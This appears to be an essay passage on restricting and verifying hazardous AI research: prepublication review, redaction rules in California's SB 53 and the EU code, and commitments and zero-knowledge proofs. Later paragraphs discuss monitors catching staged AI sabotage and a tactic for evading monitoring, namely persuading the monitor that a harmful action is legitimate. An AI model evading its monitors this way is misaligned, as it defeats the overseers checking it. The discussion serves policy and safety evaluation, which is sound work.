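A government could require researchers to submit hazardous work to an authority before publishing it, instead of letting companies decide what to publish. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists this kind of review among 28 ways to enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher also proposes full-time auditors inside AI companies, similar to the inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

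American law already allows some control over publication. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about how to design nuclear weapons as soon as somebody produces it, even if that person never had access to government secrets. In 1979, the government used the act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. About six months later, a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case.

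Under the narrower Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a government agency decides that publishing the patent application would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, the office can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. The yearly renewal resembles Navaie's review date, though the inventor has no independent committee to appeal to.

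Morland spent months reconstructing what the government wanted to hide. An AI model could make such work much faster, so blocking one article would achieve less. An authority would also struggle to identify all the research it should review. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two major language models using less computing power than eight high-end AI processors provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every group with that much hardware.

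Review before publication can stop a method from spreading, but it does not stop the company that developed the method from using it. The reviewers would also hold the most hazardous unpublished findings, which would make them an attractive target for spies. The case for review is stronger when few people could make the discovery and the harm would be severe, as with some work on pathogens.

### Legal limits on redaction

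California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years.

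SB 53 therefore accounts for the problem Fennel had with its form, since a developer doesn't have to give a reason that would reveal the secret. It does not require an independent committee or a date for reconsidering the redaction, but it does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Fennel redacted the 30 misses and told the public that its monitor reliably caught sabotage, it could be violating that rule, and the unredacted text would be the evidence.

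The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on a regulator. Companies that sign the code give their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the companies' safeguards. The public may see less than it does in California, but the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report without first suspecting a violation.

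California's law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, if they report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with it. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that redaction requires. The simplest method is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The hashes in Anthropic's ledger of unpatched flaws serve this purpose. Larder's researcher could do the same for a single finding. She writes down the finding *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes a hash of the two:

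*c* = hash(*r*, *m*)

Publishing *m* and *r* later shows that she had written exactly that finding by the earlier date. She included the random number because short descriptions are easy to guess. If she had hashed only "Larder has a buffer overrun", an attacker could have hashed a million similar sentences in seconds and looked for a match.

A hash does not show that a finding is true, because anyone can hash a false statement. A company could also hash 1,000 contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger limits this trick if the company eventually reveals every entry, so outsiders should count the entries that stay hidden as well as check the ones it reveals.

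A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a researcher wants to convince her colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. If the colours differ, she can always tell whether he swapped them. If they don't, she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

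Cryptographers can do something similar for computer programs. In principle, the researcher could prove that she has an archive that makes a particular version of Larder write outside its memory, and keep the archive secret. A vendor who doubted her would then have good reason to start on a patch.

Google's researchers lowered their estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that ECDSA relies on. In 2026, they published a zero-knowledge proof that they had the quantum circuits behind the estimate, but withheld the circuits themselves. This kind of proof can show that a secret circuit gives correct answers on test inputs and uses no more than a stated number of operations. It cannot show that engineers could build a machine reliable enough to run the circuit, so readers still have to judge Google's assumptions about hardware.

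Safety reports have the same limitation. Fennel could perhaps prove that its monitor caught 70 of the 100 staged acts without publishing any of them, but it couldn't prove that the acts resembled what a real saboteur would do, because somebody has to read them to judge that. METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's August report. The company had used a benchmark to estimate how well its models could evade monitoring, but the benchmark missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

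A proof also gives attackers a more reliable hint than an ordinary warning does. If the researcher only announces that Larder has a serious flaw, an attacker may suspect she is exaggerating, but if she proves it, he knows a search is worth his time. The proof may also have to specify the version and the type of failure. When only the maintainer needs convincing, she can give him the proof privately or send him the archive.
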